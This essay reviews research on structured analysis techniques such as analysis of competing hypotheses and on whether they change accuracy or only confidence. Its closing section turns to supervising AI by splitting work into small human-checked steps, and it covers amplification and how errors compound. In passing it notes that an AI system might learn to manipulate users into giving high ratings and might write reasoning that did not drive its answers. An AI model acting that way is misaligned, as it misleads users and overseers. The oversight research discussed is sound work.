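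In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) tested the matrix layout separately from the rest of the method. They gave 161 university students and staff a problem with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, each already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Counting only the supporting evidence favored hypothesis A, while counting the opposing evidence, with or without the supporting evidence, favored B.

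With the ACH layout, 62% chose A, compared with 67% with plain text and only 39% with the matrix turned on its side so that each hypothesis had its own row. People usually read from left to right, so the turned matrix may have made it easier to take in all the evidence about one hypothesis before moving to the next. The result is promising, but it comes from a single problem, and the turned matrix needs testing on problems with more hypotheses.

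In a second study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets did similar problems in the ACH layout. About 66% weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% used only the supporting evidence and 15% used only the opposing evidence. Most didn't show the bias that ACH is supposed to correct. But the problems specified which evidence supported which hypothesis. An analyst could weigh both sides fairly on these problems and still be biased at work when deciding what a piece of evidence means or how much it matters. In the battleship study, people seldom mistook evidence against a hypothesis for evidence in its favour, but they gave more weight to evidence that supported what they already believed.

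### Evidence described in words

Real intelligence reports rarely give exact percentages for each piece of evidence. Karvetski and Mandel therefore tested ACH with reports that used NATO's reliability grades for informants and words such as "likely". They asked 227 Canadian graduates to investigate six graffiti cases and judge whether each suspect was a gang member or a street artist. In one case, a background check suggested a street artist, an informant of unknown reliability agreed, and a completely reliable informant said the suspect was in a gang.

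These invented cases had no correct answers, so the researchers measured coherence. Before seeing the cases, each person had estimated how likely a claim was to be true given each wording or grade, and the researchers used those estimates to calculate what that person should conclude. People using ACH came no closer to these conclusions than people without it. They were also no more likely to choose the hypothesis they had called more probable. Both groups were much too cautious, and their probabilities stayed closer to 50% than their own views of the evidence justified.

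The six cases formed three pairs, with the two hypotheses swapped within each pair, so a consistent person would have swapped their answers too. People using ACH were off from perfect consistency by an average of 22 percentage points and the others by 18, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = .051). If anything, this goes against the common belief that a fixed procedure makes judgments more consistent.

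Participants using the matrix also gave weight to worthless evidence. An informant who is right half the time about a question with two answers is no better than a coin toss, so the informant's claim should get the same rating under both hypotheses. But participants tended to rate it as support for whatever the informant had said. According to the researchers' model, such a claim moved the scores about a third as much as one that was certain to be true.

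Karvetski and Mandel suggest that carrying out the steps takes attention away from the question. If so, ACH might hurt the best analysts' reasoning most and still help the weakest. The battleship study fits this idea loosely, since only the people without experience seemed to benefit. The finding that people using TRACE reasoned better than people following fixed steps also fits loosely. Nobody has tested the idea directly, but an agency could do so by measuring analysts' accuracy before teaching them the method.

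### The case for keeping ACH

Some evidence favours ACH. In 2000, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, published a comparison of ACH with less formal methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes him as finding a significant advantage for ACH. Cheikes and colleagues call his results mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another.

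Coulthart reviewed 12 structured techniques in 2017 and concluded that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject this conclusion because the earlier studies were small, often had no suitable control group and almost never measured accuracy. Their criticism seems right, and Coulthart's review also predates most of the larger experiments.

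A better argument is that ACH leaves a record. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends the method for controversial issues, when analysts want to show what they considered and how they reached their judgment. If the landlord's prediction turns out to be wrong, anyone with the matrix can see that the coffee contract was the deciding evidence. A colleague can also challenge one rating without arguing about the whole conclusion.

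ACH can provide this benefit without improving accuracy, but only if the matrix shows how the analyst actually reached the conclusion. In the tribe experiment, Dhami and colleagues found that nine of the 25 people who used ACH reached final conclusions that didn't match their own revised matrices. Those matrices would have misled a reviewer about the analysts' reasoning. Among the 16 untrained analysts whose work could be checked this way, every conclusion matched.

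In a 2016 pilot study, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, compared intelligence publications that used structured techniques with others that didn't. Those that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications, which may well help policymakers prepare for unlikely outcomes. But analysts may be more likely to use structured techniques on questions that already have many possible outcomes, so the techniques might not be the reason for the difference. A report can also cover more outcomes without correctly judging which of them will happen.

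Supporters can also say that the experiments were too easy. Writing things down should help most when there is too much to remember, and 12 characteristics on a sheet of paper are much easier to keep track of than months of conflicting reports. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on a simple problem would succeed on a harder one. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a shopping list can be valuable for 40 items even though it is useless for two. The battleship study comes closest to testing this because it used 60 pieces of evidence, but it had too few participants to settle the matter, and its problem had no correct answer.

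### Devil's advocates and brainstorming

Agencies also use simpler techniques to make analysts consider other possibilities. In devil's advocacy, someone argues against the group's preferred conclusion whether or not they believe it is wrong. In a 1990 review of experiments, the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that this led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. But a devil's advocate may be a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found in 2001 that real dissenters prompted more and better ideas than devil's advocates did.

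One person can do something similar alone. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which people who imagined how they would have reacted if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way became less likely to dismiss evidence against their views. The landlord could ask, "If she had refused to sign the coffee contract, would I have taken that as proof that she was selling?" This takes a few seconds and needs no matrix, but being less dismissive of evidence doesn't guarantee a more accurate conclusion.

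Analysts using ACH can't pick a hypothesis that nobody has listed, so brainstorming is a natural way to begin. But groups that brainstorm aloud usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone and then combining their lists. A major reason, as the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987, is that only one person can speak at a time. Agencies can avoid this by having analysts write down their hypotheses separately before they meet. More hypotheses aren't always better, though. In the tribe experiment, participants who judged the probabilities of four possibilities separately gave totals far above 100%, and a longer list could make that worse.

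### ACH since 2024

Agencies still use these techniques. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in their study of layouts, described ACH as commonly used and noted that structured techniques had spread to law enforcement and business. Keatley (2025), in *Prioritizing patterns in evidence*, applied ACH to a real homicide and recommended that police use it to decide which theories to pursue first. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, studied it as a way to stop expert witnesses from favouring the side that hired them, but described the evidence for it as limited.

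Any agency that trains analysts in groups could get better evidence on whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) improves accuracy, at very little cost. It could randomly choose half of each group to learn ACH first, have everyone forecast the same real events before the other half starts, and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. After a few years, it would have far more data than a study of 50 analysts judging one imaginary detainee can provide.

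## Whether structure changes accuracy or only confidence

If filling in an ACH matrix makes the café's landlord much surer of a conclusion they already held, they may skip the phone call to the owner that would have settled the question. Researchers have mostly studied accuracy and confidence separately, so they can seldom tell when a method raises confidence without improving accuracy.

### Four possible outcomes

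A method can improve accuracy or not, and it can noticeably raise confidence or not. The table gives the clearest example of each combination.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Higher | A seminar in argument mapping, though the students rated their skills, not their answers |
| Better | Not noticeably higher | Splitting an estimate of the world's wheat harvest |
| No better | Higher | Giving people more information about a patient or a horse race |
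| No better | Not higher | Splitting an estimate of the number of Argentine immigrants |

A fall in confidence can be useful even if accuracy stays the same, as long as people were overconfident to begin with. If they were already too cautious, it makes their judgments worse.

Only a few of the studies described so far measured both accuracy and confidence. MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment did, as did the two from 1993 in which people gave ranges, since the width of a range shows how sure someone is. In the 1996 experiments with graduate business students, combining conditional probabilities made the answers more accurate and less extreme. But a formula produced those answers, so the students may have felt just as sure as before.

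The evidence is even thinner for ACH and argument maps. None of the experiments described earlier on either method compared how sure people felt with how often they were right. The closest evidence is from the tribe problem, where analysts using ACH gave each tribe a higher average probability than other analysts did, without being more accurate. This probably doesn't show greater confidence, because an analyst who felt sure of one tribe would have given the other three low probabilities.

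### Splitting an estimate makes people slightly less sure

MacGregor and Armstrong counted an answer as close if it missed the truth by no more than 10%. People who estimated a quantity directly gave their answers a 38.9% chance of being close, on average, but only 10.9% were. People who estimated its parts put the chance at 32.6%, and 9.0% of their answers were close. Splitting the estimate therefore lowered confidence by about six percentage points without raising the share of close answers.

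MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting made people slightly better calibrated, because the gap between the share of close answers they expected and the share they got was 23.6 points with splitting and 28.0 without. That conclusion depends on measuring overconfidence as a difference rather than a ratio. Both groups expected about 3.6 times as many close answers as they got, so by that measure splitting made no difference.

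The 10% standard also misses the cases where splitting worked. On the wheat question, splitting cut the average error from a factor of 46 to a factor of 7, which is still too large to count as close.

The paper gives people's confidence separately for six of the ten problems. The last column of this table shows whether splitting a problem made the average error smaller or larger.

| Quantity | Stated chance of being within 10%, direct | Stated chance, split | Error with splitting |
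|---|---|---|---|
| US presidents | 64.4% | 35.2% | Larger |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 54.9% | 55.8% | Smaller |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 32.1% | 24.6% | Larger |
| US bank failures | 28.0% | 18.9% | Larger |
| Argentine immigrants | 24.4% | 16.8% | Larger |
| World wheat harvest | 18.9% | 19.9% | Smaller |

More than half of the total drop comes from the question about presidents. People who already have a good idea of the answer may start to doubt it when they have to work it out from parts.

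Confidence fell on all four problems where splitting increased the error, and rose slightly on the two where it reduced the error. This could mean that people can tell when splitting a problem is making their answer worse, which would help them decide whether to trust the result. But with only six problems, this pattern would occur by chance about one time in 15, and MacGregor and Armstrong didn't set out to test for it.

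Working through the parts may explain only some of the drop in confidence. Before starting each problem, volunteers rated how much they knew about the topic on a scale from 1 to 10. The splitting group gave lower ratings on all six problems (an average of 4.5 instead of 5.5 for the coin), even though, unless they had read ahead, they hadn't yet estimated any of that problem's parts. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that the effort of dealing with complicated problems affected how people rated themselves.

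They also point out that their result agrees with a 1990 study by Sniezek, Paese and Switzer, who concluded that people become less confident when they process a problem more. That study was about how choosing an answer affects confidence in it, so it supports the general idea more than any particular way of splitting an estimate.

Lower confidence could help indirectly by making people more willing to accept advice. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) tested whether people ignore helpful equations because they are overconfident in their own intuition. Participants used five facts about a prospective juror to judge whether the juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and they could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. If overconfidence keeps people from using such an equation, a method that makes them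 doubt themselves could improve their final answers even if it didn't improve their first ones.

### More information can make people surer without making them more accurate

In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, ranging from psychology undergraduates to practising clinicians, a case file about a real man. They read it in four parts, and after each part they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his personality and behaviour. Guessing would have given an accuracy of 20%. Their average accuracy was 26% after the first part and 28% after the last, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

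Paul Slovic found something similar with eight experienced horse-race handicappers in 1973. Each handicapper chose the facts he most wanted from a list of 88, such as the jockey's record or the weight the horse would carry. He then predicted the results of 40 past races four times, using his top 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts. With five facts, the handicappers' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With more facts, all eight became steadily more confident, but their average accuracy stayed the same. Accuracy improved for two handicappers, fell for three and didn't change for three.

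The handicappers picked their best five facts first, so the other 35 unsurprisingly added little. Their mistake was to treat those 35 as if they added a lot. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which extra information raised confidence more than accuracy. Tsai and colleagues think people have a limited ability to use additional information and don't allow for this when they judge how sure to be.

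Extra information can also make predictions worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) describes a betting experiment with real money in which sports fans earned less when they knew the teams' names, but still believed that knowing the names helped. But in a 1986 experiment, people who had more information about a quantity made better predictions and gave wider ranges, so they were less overconfident.

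A matrix with 60 rows could plausibly make an analyst more confident, as a thick case file does, because both make a conclusion look well supported. But Oskamp and Slovic varied the amount of information, not how people organised it. ACH also tells analysts to remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, which might limit any increase in confidence. Researchers could test whether the matrix itself raises confidence by giving all participants the same evidence and asking only half to put it in a matrix.

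### Explaining how something works

Some kinds of structure make people notice how little they know. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. The drop was much smaller or absent when people named capital cities, described a procedure or retold the plot of a film.

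People probably overestimate how well they understand devices because they rarely have to explain how one works, so they mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it does it. They find out much more often whether they can name a capital city. In 2016, Johnson, Murphy and Messer found that when people briefly thought about how well they could explain something step by step, their overestimates fell almost as much as when they wrote a full explanation, at least for complicated objects.

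Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman applied the same idea in 2013 to political policies such as a flat tax and merit pay for teachers. After explaining step by step how a policy would work, people rated their understanding of it lower and took less extreme positions. People who instead listed their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy did not become more moderate.

Only half of this result held up in three preregistered replications that Crawford and Ruscio published in 2021, with more than 1,000 participants in total. As in the original study, explaining a policy made people rate their understanding of it lower, but it didn't make their positions less extreme.

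An argument map consists mostly of reasons, so drawing one may not lower people's confidence the way explaining a mechanism does. A councillor who supports the café's pavement tables can write "The other shops need customers" without asking how someone drinking coffee outside becomes a customer next door. Thomason's rules for finding unstated premises lead people to ask that question, so a carefully drawn map might lower their confidence where a quick list of reasons wouldn't. None of the explanation experiments tested this, or whether people who became less confident answered other questions more accurately.

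### Giving reasons for a judgment

Analysing reasons can also change the judgment itself. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (an average correlation of 0.55), but the average correlation was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the courses that earlier students had rated highly.

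Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words and then change their opinion to fit those reasons. A student might write that a jam is lumpy, because lumps are easy to describe, then rate it lower even though the lumps hadn't spoiled the taste.

Disagreeing with an expert about jam isn't clearly a mistake, so a test with right answers is more convincing. In 1999, Halberstadt and Levine asked basketball fans to predict the results of college tournament games. Fans who analysed their reasons beforehand picked fewer winners than fans who didn't.

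The harm from giving reasons seems to depend on the task. McMackin and Slovic reported in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating quantities such as the length of the Amazon. People can estimate a river's length from facts they know, such as the width of a continent, but they may have no better guide to an advertisement's appeal than their first reaction.

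These results probably differ from the evidence that rating several attributes improves hiring decisions because people combined the parts into an answer differently. The café's owner chooses her attributes before meeting any applicants, gives each one a fixed weight and adds up the scores. The jam tasters thought of their reasons on the spot and then formed a new overall impression, so a minor feature that was easy to describe could have too much influence. Argument maps also leave the weighing to the user, so they may carry the same risk, especially on questions of taste.

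### What users think of a method

In an anonymous survey by Cullen and colleagues, students in the Princeton seminar on argument mapping gave it an average rating of 4.9 out of 5 for improving their ability to construct and evaluate written arguments. They gave the same average for reading academic articles, and 4.2 for whether their new skills would help in other courses.

The students' test scores also rose, so the ratings matched the direction of the change, but they are much less informative about its size. Gains on the LSAT questions averaged 2.6, with a standard deviation of 2.8. If the gains were normally distributed, about one student in six did no better the second time, yet almost everyone gave the seminar top marks. Students may have been rating how much they enjoyed the course or how hard they had worked. Control students didn't rate their own courses in the same way, so there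 is no way to tell how unusual a rating of 4.9 is.

Changing the method can also leave people's impressions of a problem's difficulty almost unchanged. Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to act as expert witnesses and judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. The case was deliberately ambiguous and had no correct answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average difficulty rating was 42 among people using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and 41 among those using the standard German procedure.

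Who had hired the participants made a bigger difference. Before reading the same case file, each participant got a letter and a summary of a phone call from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Those hired by the defence, who had heard only its side, found the case 13 points easier than those hired by the court, who had heard both. The matrix did not reduce this gap. An expert who finds an ambiguous case easy has probably missed some of the ambiguity, though finding a case easy isn't quite the same as feeling confident about it. The result needs repeating, because the alleged victim's lawyer also gave a one-sided briefing and it had no clear effect of this kind.

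Users' impressions matter because agencies have relied on them. Mandel and colleagues write that agencies adopted most structured techniques because the techniques looked as if they should work. In a 2010 online discussion, Heuer questioned whether ACH needed experimental testing, since common sense suggested that its main steps would help.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), describes a pilot study that evaluated these techniques partly through structured interviews with analysts. Interviews are a good way to learn whether people find a technique too slow or too confusing, but they are a poor test of whether it improves accuracy, because analysts seldom get systematic feedback on which of their judgments were right.

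Some supporters, such as Gustafson in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, value structured techniques mainly for making reasoning better, more transparent and easier to defend, rather than for improving accuracy. Gustafson adds that even if the techniques improve accuracy only modestly, they reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgment. But a catastrophic misjudgment is a very large error, so this is also a claim about accuracy and needs the same kind of evidence. A report that is easy to defend could increase that risk if a commander trusts it more than its accuracy justifies.

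### Correcting too far and adding noise

In *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018), Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argue that structured analytic techniques might make judgments worse, partly because most biases have an opposite. People can be overconfident or underconfident, for instance, but the techniques are designed to push in only one direction, and agencies don't measure whether the techniques have pushed too far.

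Suppose that events an analyst calls 70% likely happen 80% of the time. If training makes her worry about overconfidence and she starts saying 60%, her error doubles from 10 points to 20. This is a realistic concern, because Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that Canadian strategic intelligence forecasts were underconfident on the whole. But MacGregor and Armstrong's volunteers were overconfident by more than 20 points and would probably have benefited from the same training. An agency therefore needs to measure its analysts' calibration before it tries to correct it.

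Chang and colleagues also raise the problem of noise, or random variation in judgments. Filling in a matrix for 12 items of evidence and four hypotheses takes 48 ratings, many of which an analyst might change on another day. Chang and colleagues suspect that splitting problems up this way makes analysts' judgments less reliable overall, but note that nobody had tested this.

This argument is too pessimistic about splitting judgments in general. Averaging many ratings cancels much of their noise, and Cho's participants scored imaginary jobs more consistently when they rated more attributes. The argument is stronger against analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), where the ranking can depend on whether an analyst rated a few items 0 or −1.

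Otzipka and Volbert's results offer some support for it. The average credibility rating was about the same with ACH (26 out of 100) as without it (24), but ratings varied more among people using ACH. Within groups hired by the same side, the standard deviation was about 20 points with ACH and 15 without it, and all seven outliers were from people using ACH. When the averages are this close, the more scattered ratings have the larger average squared error whatever the right answer is. The extra scatter could be due to chance, since the researchers' test for unequal spread across their six groups wasn't significant.

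## Supervising AI by having people check one small step at a time

An analyst filling in the 48 cells of a matrix can read all the evidence first, but someone supervising an AI system may not have time to. Suppose the café's owner wants to open 50 more cafés, and an AI system has written her a 2,000-page plan. Nobody at her bank can read it all, so the bank gives each page to a different employee and approves the plan if every page passes.

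Some proposals for supervising AI rely on people each checking one small piece of the work, but there is still little evidence that they judge it more accurately than people who see all of it. In the most detailed experiment, people who each saw one piece caught some false claims but also rejected many true ones.

### Work that people can't judge as a whole

Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their answers, but this fails if the raters can't tell good answers from bad ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Raters could wait to see how a policy turns out, but that could take years. Rating something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, can backfire, because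 a system trained to increase it might learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Factored cognition means solving a large task by splitting it among people or models that each see only a small part. The research organisation Ought ran the best-known experiments on it with people. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks readers to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question, with 100 equally capable assistants who work almost instantly. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, more than 10,000 people can contribute to the answer, although none spends more than 15 minutes.

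Factored cognition divides up work more strictly than companies do. Engineers who design a car's brakes know they are working on a car, whereas someone doing factored cognition should be able to solve their part of a physics problem without knowing that the problem is about physics.

### How iterated amplification works

Christiano and colleagues proposed using this kind of splitting to train an AI system, in a method called iterated amplification:

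1. A person receives a hard question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the AI system answers the smaller question.
3. The person repeats this several times, then uses the answers to answer the original question.
4. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of the work, so that the person doesn't have to do it thousands of times.
5. The second model and copies of the AI system answer many more questions together.
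6. The AI system learns to produce the same answers by itself, without splitting the question.

The steps then repeat with the improved system. At first the system answers at random, so the person has to do all the work. Once it has learned to copy the person's simplest answers, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, which the system then learns to answer too. If all goes well, it ends up answering roughly as a huge team of people would, without anyone having had to judge a huge task.

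The key assumption, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that a person can coordinate several copies of the system to do better than one copy working alone. The improvement need only be slight, because gains can build up over many rounds. Christiano and colleagues point out that organisations often outperform individuals. But people in an organisation usually know what the whole project is for and can ask each other about it, so the comparison is weaker support for splitting work among people who don't know its purpose and can't ask.

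The assumption also requires people to split questions well and combine the answers sensibly. A poor split can make people's answers much worse, as it did when they estimated the number of Argentine immigrants. In iterated amplification, the system would learn from such answers and use them in the next round.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training procedure on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A hand-written program split up the problems in place of a person. The system learned all five tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't test the assumption that people can split up real problems.

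That was still an open question in May 2026, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), at least for the research needed to make AI safe. Some of the parts will be hard to judge too. For example, experts who agree about everything else may still disagree about how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to whether another is scheming. Splitting can still help if people judge each part more accurately than the whole, but the earlier arithmetic on estimates shows that this may not be enough when there are many parts.

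### How errors build up

Suppose an argument has several steps, every step is sound, and the conclusion needs all of them. A different person checks each step, and the argument fails if anyone rejects one. If checkers wrongly reject a sound step with probability e, and their errors are unrelated, the chance of rejecting a valid argument with n steps is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If people wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, they reject 41% of valid five-step arguments and 88% of valid 20-step arguments. To reject only 10% of valid 20-step arguments, they could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 190.

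An error rate of 10% is realistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos item by item. They wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings and caught only 44% of the errors researchers had planted. Those ratings weren't steps in an argument, but the table shows what would happen if people checked such steps equally well.

| Steps | Chance of rejecting a valid argument | Chance of rejecting an argument with one flawed step |
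|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 44% |
| 5 | 41% | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 92% |

With 20 steps, the verdict is almost no evidence of whether the argument is valid. Most of the flawed arguments are rejected because someone objects to a sound step, not because anyone finds the flaw.

The calculation is too pessimistic for arguments with several independent reasons, since the conclusion can still hold if one of them fails. A valid 20-step argument also gets two false alarms on average, and the bank could ask more people to check only the flagged steps before rejecting the argument.

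### What repeated checking can repair

Another remedy is to have several people check each step and go with the majority. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of sound steps and their errors are unrelated, the majority will wrongly reject far fewer.

| Checkers per step | Sound steps rejected | Valid 5-step arguments rejected | Valid 20-step arguments rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 41% | 88% |
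| 3 | 2.8% | 13% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4% | 16% |

But a majority vote catches fewer flaws than a single checker would if each person is more likely to miss a flaw than to catch it. If each of five checkers has a 44% chance of catching a flaw, a majority of them will catch it only 39% of the time. The bank could instead require fewer objections to reject a step. With 20 checkers, a sound step would get about two objections on average and a flawed step about nine, so rejecting any step with six or more would usually give the right answer.

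This works only if the checkers' errors are unrelated. A catch rate of 44% could mean that each person has a 44% chance of spotting any flaw, or that everyone spots the same 44% of flaws and nobody spots the rest. In the second case, extra checkers catch no more flaws. The reality is probably in between, since the experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest. Similarly, if a sound step looks wrong to almost everyone, asking more people will only confirm the mistake.

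*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses separate error rates for how often a check lets a false claim through even when done properly, and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. If ten people repeat the same check, they can correct one another's slips, but they will all pass a false claim that the check itself can't catch.

Some flaws aren't visible in any single step. One page of the café plan might list a 6 p.m. closing time for every café, while another, 900 pages later, includes income from evening sales. Both pages look fine by themselves, so thousands of people could check each one without noticing the problem.

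### Film reviews, one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people could judge an argument correctly if each saw only one step. For each argument, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations."

The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Some participants saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and judged how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true. Others saw one smaller claim with its quotations and judged how likely it was to be true. Neither group saw the full review.

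Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps, and at least four people judged each step. An argument passed only if all its steps did. For comparison, Ought had people judge the main claim with no evidence, or with a few quotations but no smaller claims.

| What people saw | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Correct overall |
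|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim only | 2 of 25 | 26 of 26 | 55% |
| Main claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 24 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of the longer argument | 10 of 24 | 24 of 25 | 69% |

People who judged the argument one step at a time accepted only one false claim, but they rejected more than half of the true ones. Someone who rejected everything would have been right 51% of the time. People judging steps did only slightly better than people who saw the main claim with quotations, and some of them had slightly more text to work with. Ought concluded that the results don't show a difference between the two methods.

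These figures are also the most favourable ones, because Ought chose how to combine people's judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row of the table. With other reasonable rules, accuracy for the longer arguments fell as low as 55%. Under one rule, a step passed if about three-quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than false. That rule accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. If errors on different steps were unrelated, rejecting half of the true claims would require an error rate of about 15% per step, even with several people judging each step.

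Having more people check each step could fix only some of this. People disagreed widely about the same step, and combining more judgments would reduce the effect of that disagreement. But the average judgment was usually above 50% even for claims that the experts considered false, and adding judges would not correct that error. Participants did rate true claims higher than false ones, so a stricter threshold could help, but Ought would have to set it before seeing the answers.

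Ought analyzed the nine false claims that passed and found that in eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence, which suggests why they were too trusting. For example, one claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but not that he was glad because of its politics. He was in fact praising the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the missing evidence because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

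Missing context caused other mistakes. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The full review made this clear, partly by mentioning that one of them had graduated from college, but no short quotation did.

Mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims. Some claims were also hard to support with a few quotations because a reviewer can convey an opinion over several paragraphs without stating it. Longer arguments might capture more of that evidence, as Ought hoped, but they would also give people more steps to get wrong.

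Ought's staff wrote the claims used in the experiment and chose ones that suited short arguments, so the results may not apply to harder claims. No group judged the complete argument, so the experiment can't show whether people do better when they see one step or all of them.

### Programming in ten-minute shifts

In an earlier experiment, from September to November 2018, people worked on programming puzzles in relay. Each person spent ten minutes on a puzzle, then handed their notes and code to someone who had never seen it. According to *solving math problems by relay*, a later account of the project, groups solved some of the puzzles but were less efficient than one person working alone.

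One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The work went better when an earlier player had set a self-contained task. For one puzzle about prime numbers, the next player only had to write a fast test of whether a number was prime, and could do that without understanding the rest.

The organiser thought the experiment provided little evidence about factored cognition in general, because the choice of puzzles, the software or the mix of people might have caused the groups' difficulties. But it suggests that whoever splits up a problem has the hardest job. That person also has to understand the whole problem, which factored cognition is supposed to make unnecessary.

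### Summarising books in pieces

OpenAI tried splitting on a more realistic task, summarising whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an early language model, to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until there was one summary of the book. People trained the models by writing summaries of single pieces and choosing the better of two model-written summaries. They didn't need to read the whole book, and having to do so would have made each judgment more than 50 times as expensive.

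Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular new books and rate summaries of it. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people and often read like lists of events.

The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries of individual pieces, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next. During training, people judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which at higher levels consisted of other summaries. A summary that faithfully repeated a mistake in one of them would look accurate.

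In one such mistake, the model misread a scene in *Pride and Prejudice* where a man asks for the heroine's hand. It wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted a dance. Splitting a text can also lose details that matter only in combination, such as signs of growing resentment that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

Wu and colleagues showed that people can train a useful system without seeing the whole task. They didn't train a comparable model on judgments of whole books, so their results don't show how much splitting the task reduced quality.

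### Splitting questions among copies of a model

Checking an AI system's reasoning helps only if that reasoning led to its answer. Language models can write plausible steps that had little effect on their conclusions. In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether splitting questions into smaller ones would make the written steps influence the answers more (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*).

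In one method, the model reasoned step by step in a single piece of text. In the other, it wrote a list of smaller questions, and separate copies of the model answered them without seeing the original question. For example, when the question was whether Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch, one copy gave the size of a Great Dane and another gave the size of a pouch. The model then used these answers to choose its answer to the original question.

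| Measure | Reasoning in one text | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after researchers added a mistake to the reasoning | 9.6% | 33.6% |
| Correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one | 64.7% | 72.6% |

Splitting the questions lowered the model's accuracy by about four percentage points, but its answers depended more on the steps it had written down. When the user made a wrong suggestion, splitting gave more correct answers, because copies of the model that never saw the suggestion couldn't be swayed by it.

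The greater dependence on each step makes a single mistake more likely to spoil the answer. EleutherAI's *factored cognition*, which describes experiments where GPT-3 did arithmetic in pieces, found that mistakes increased as problems needed more levels of splitting. Both projects used models far weaker than today's, so the loss of accuracy may now be smaller. Neither tested whether people could check the steps.

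### Recent tests with people

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct recent test. The researchers randomly assigned 125 students to see AI-written solutions to school maths problems either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive displays. Each student checked ten solutions and, if one seemed wrong, said which step contained the error.

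| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Errors located |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simple computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

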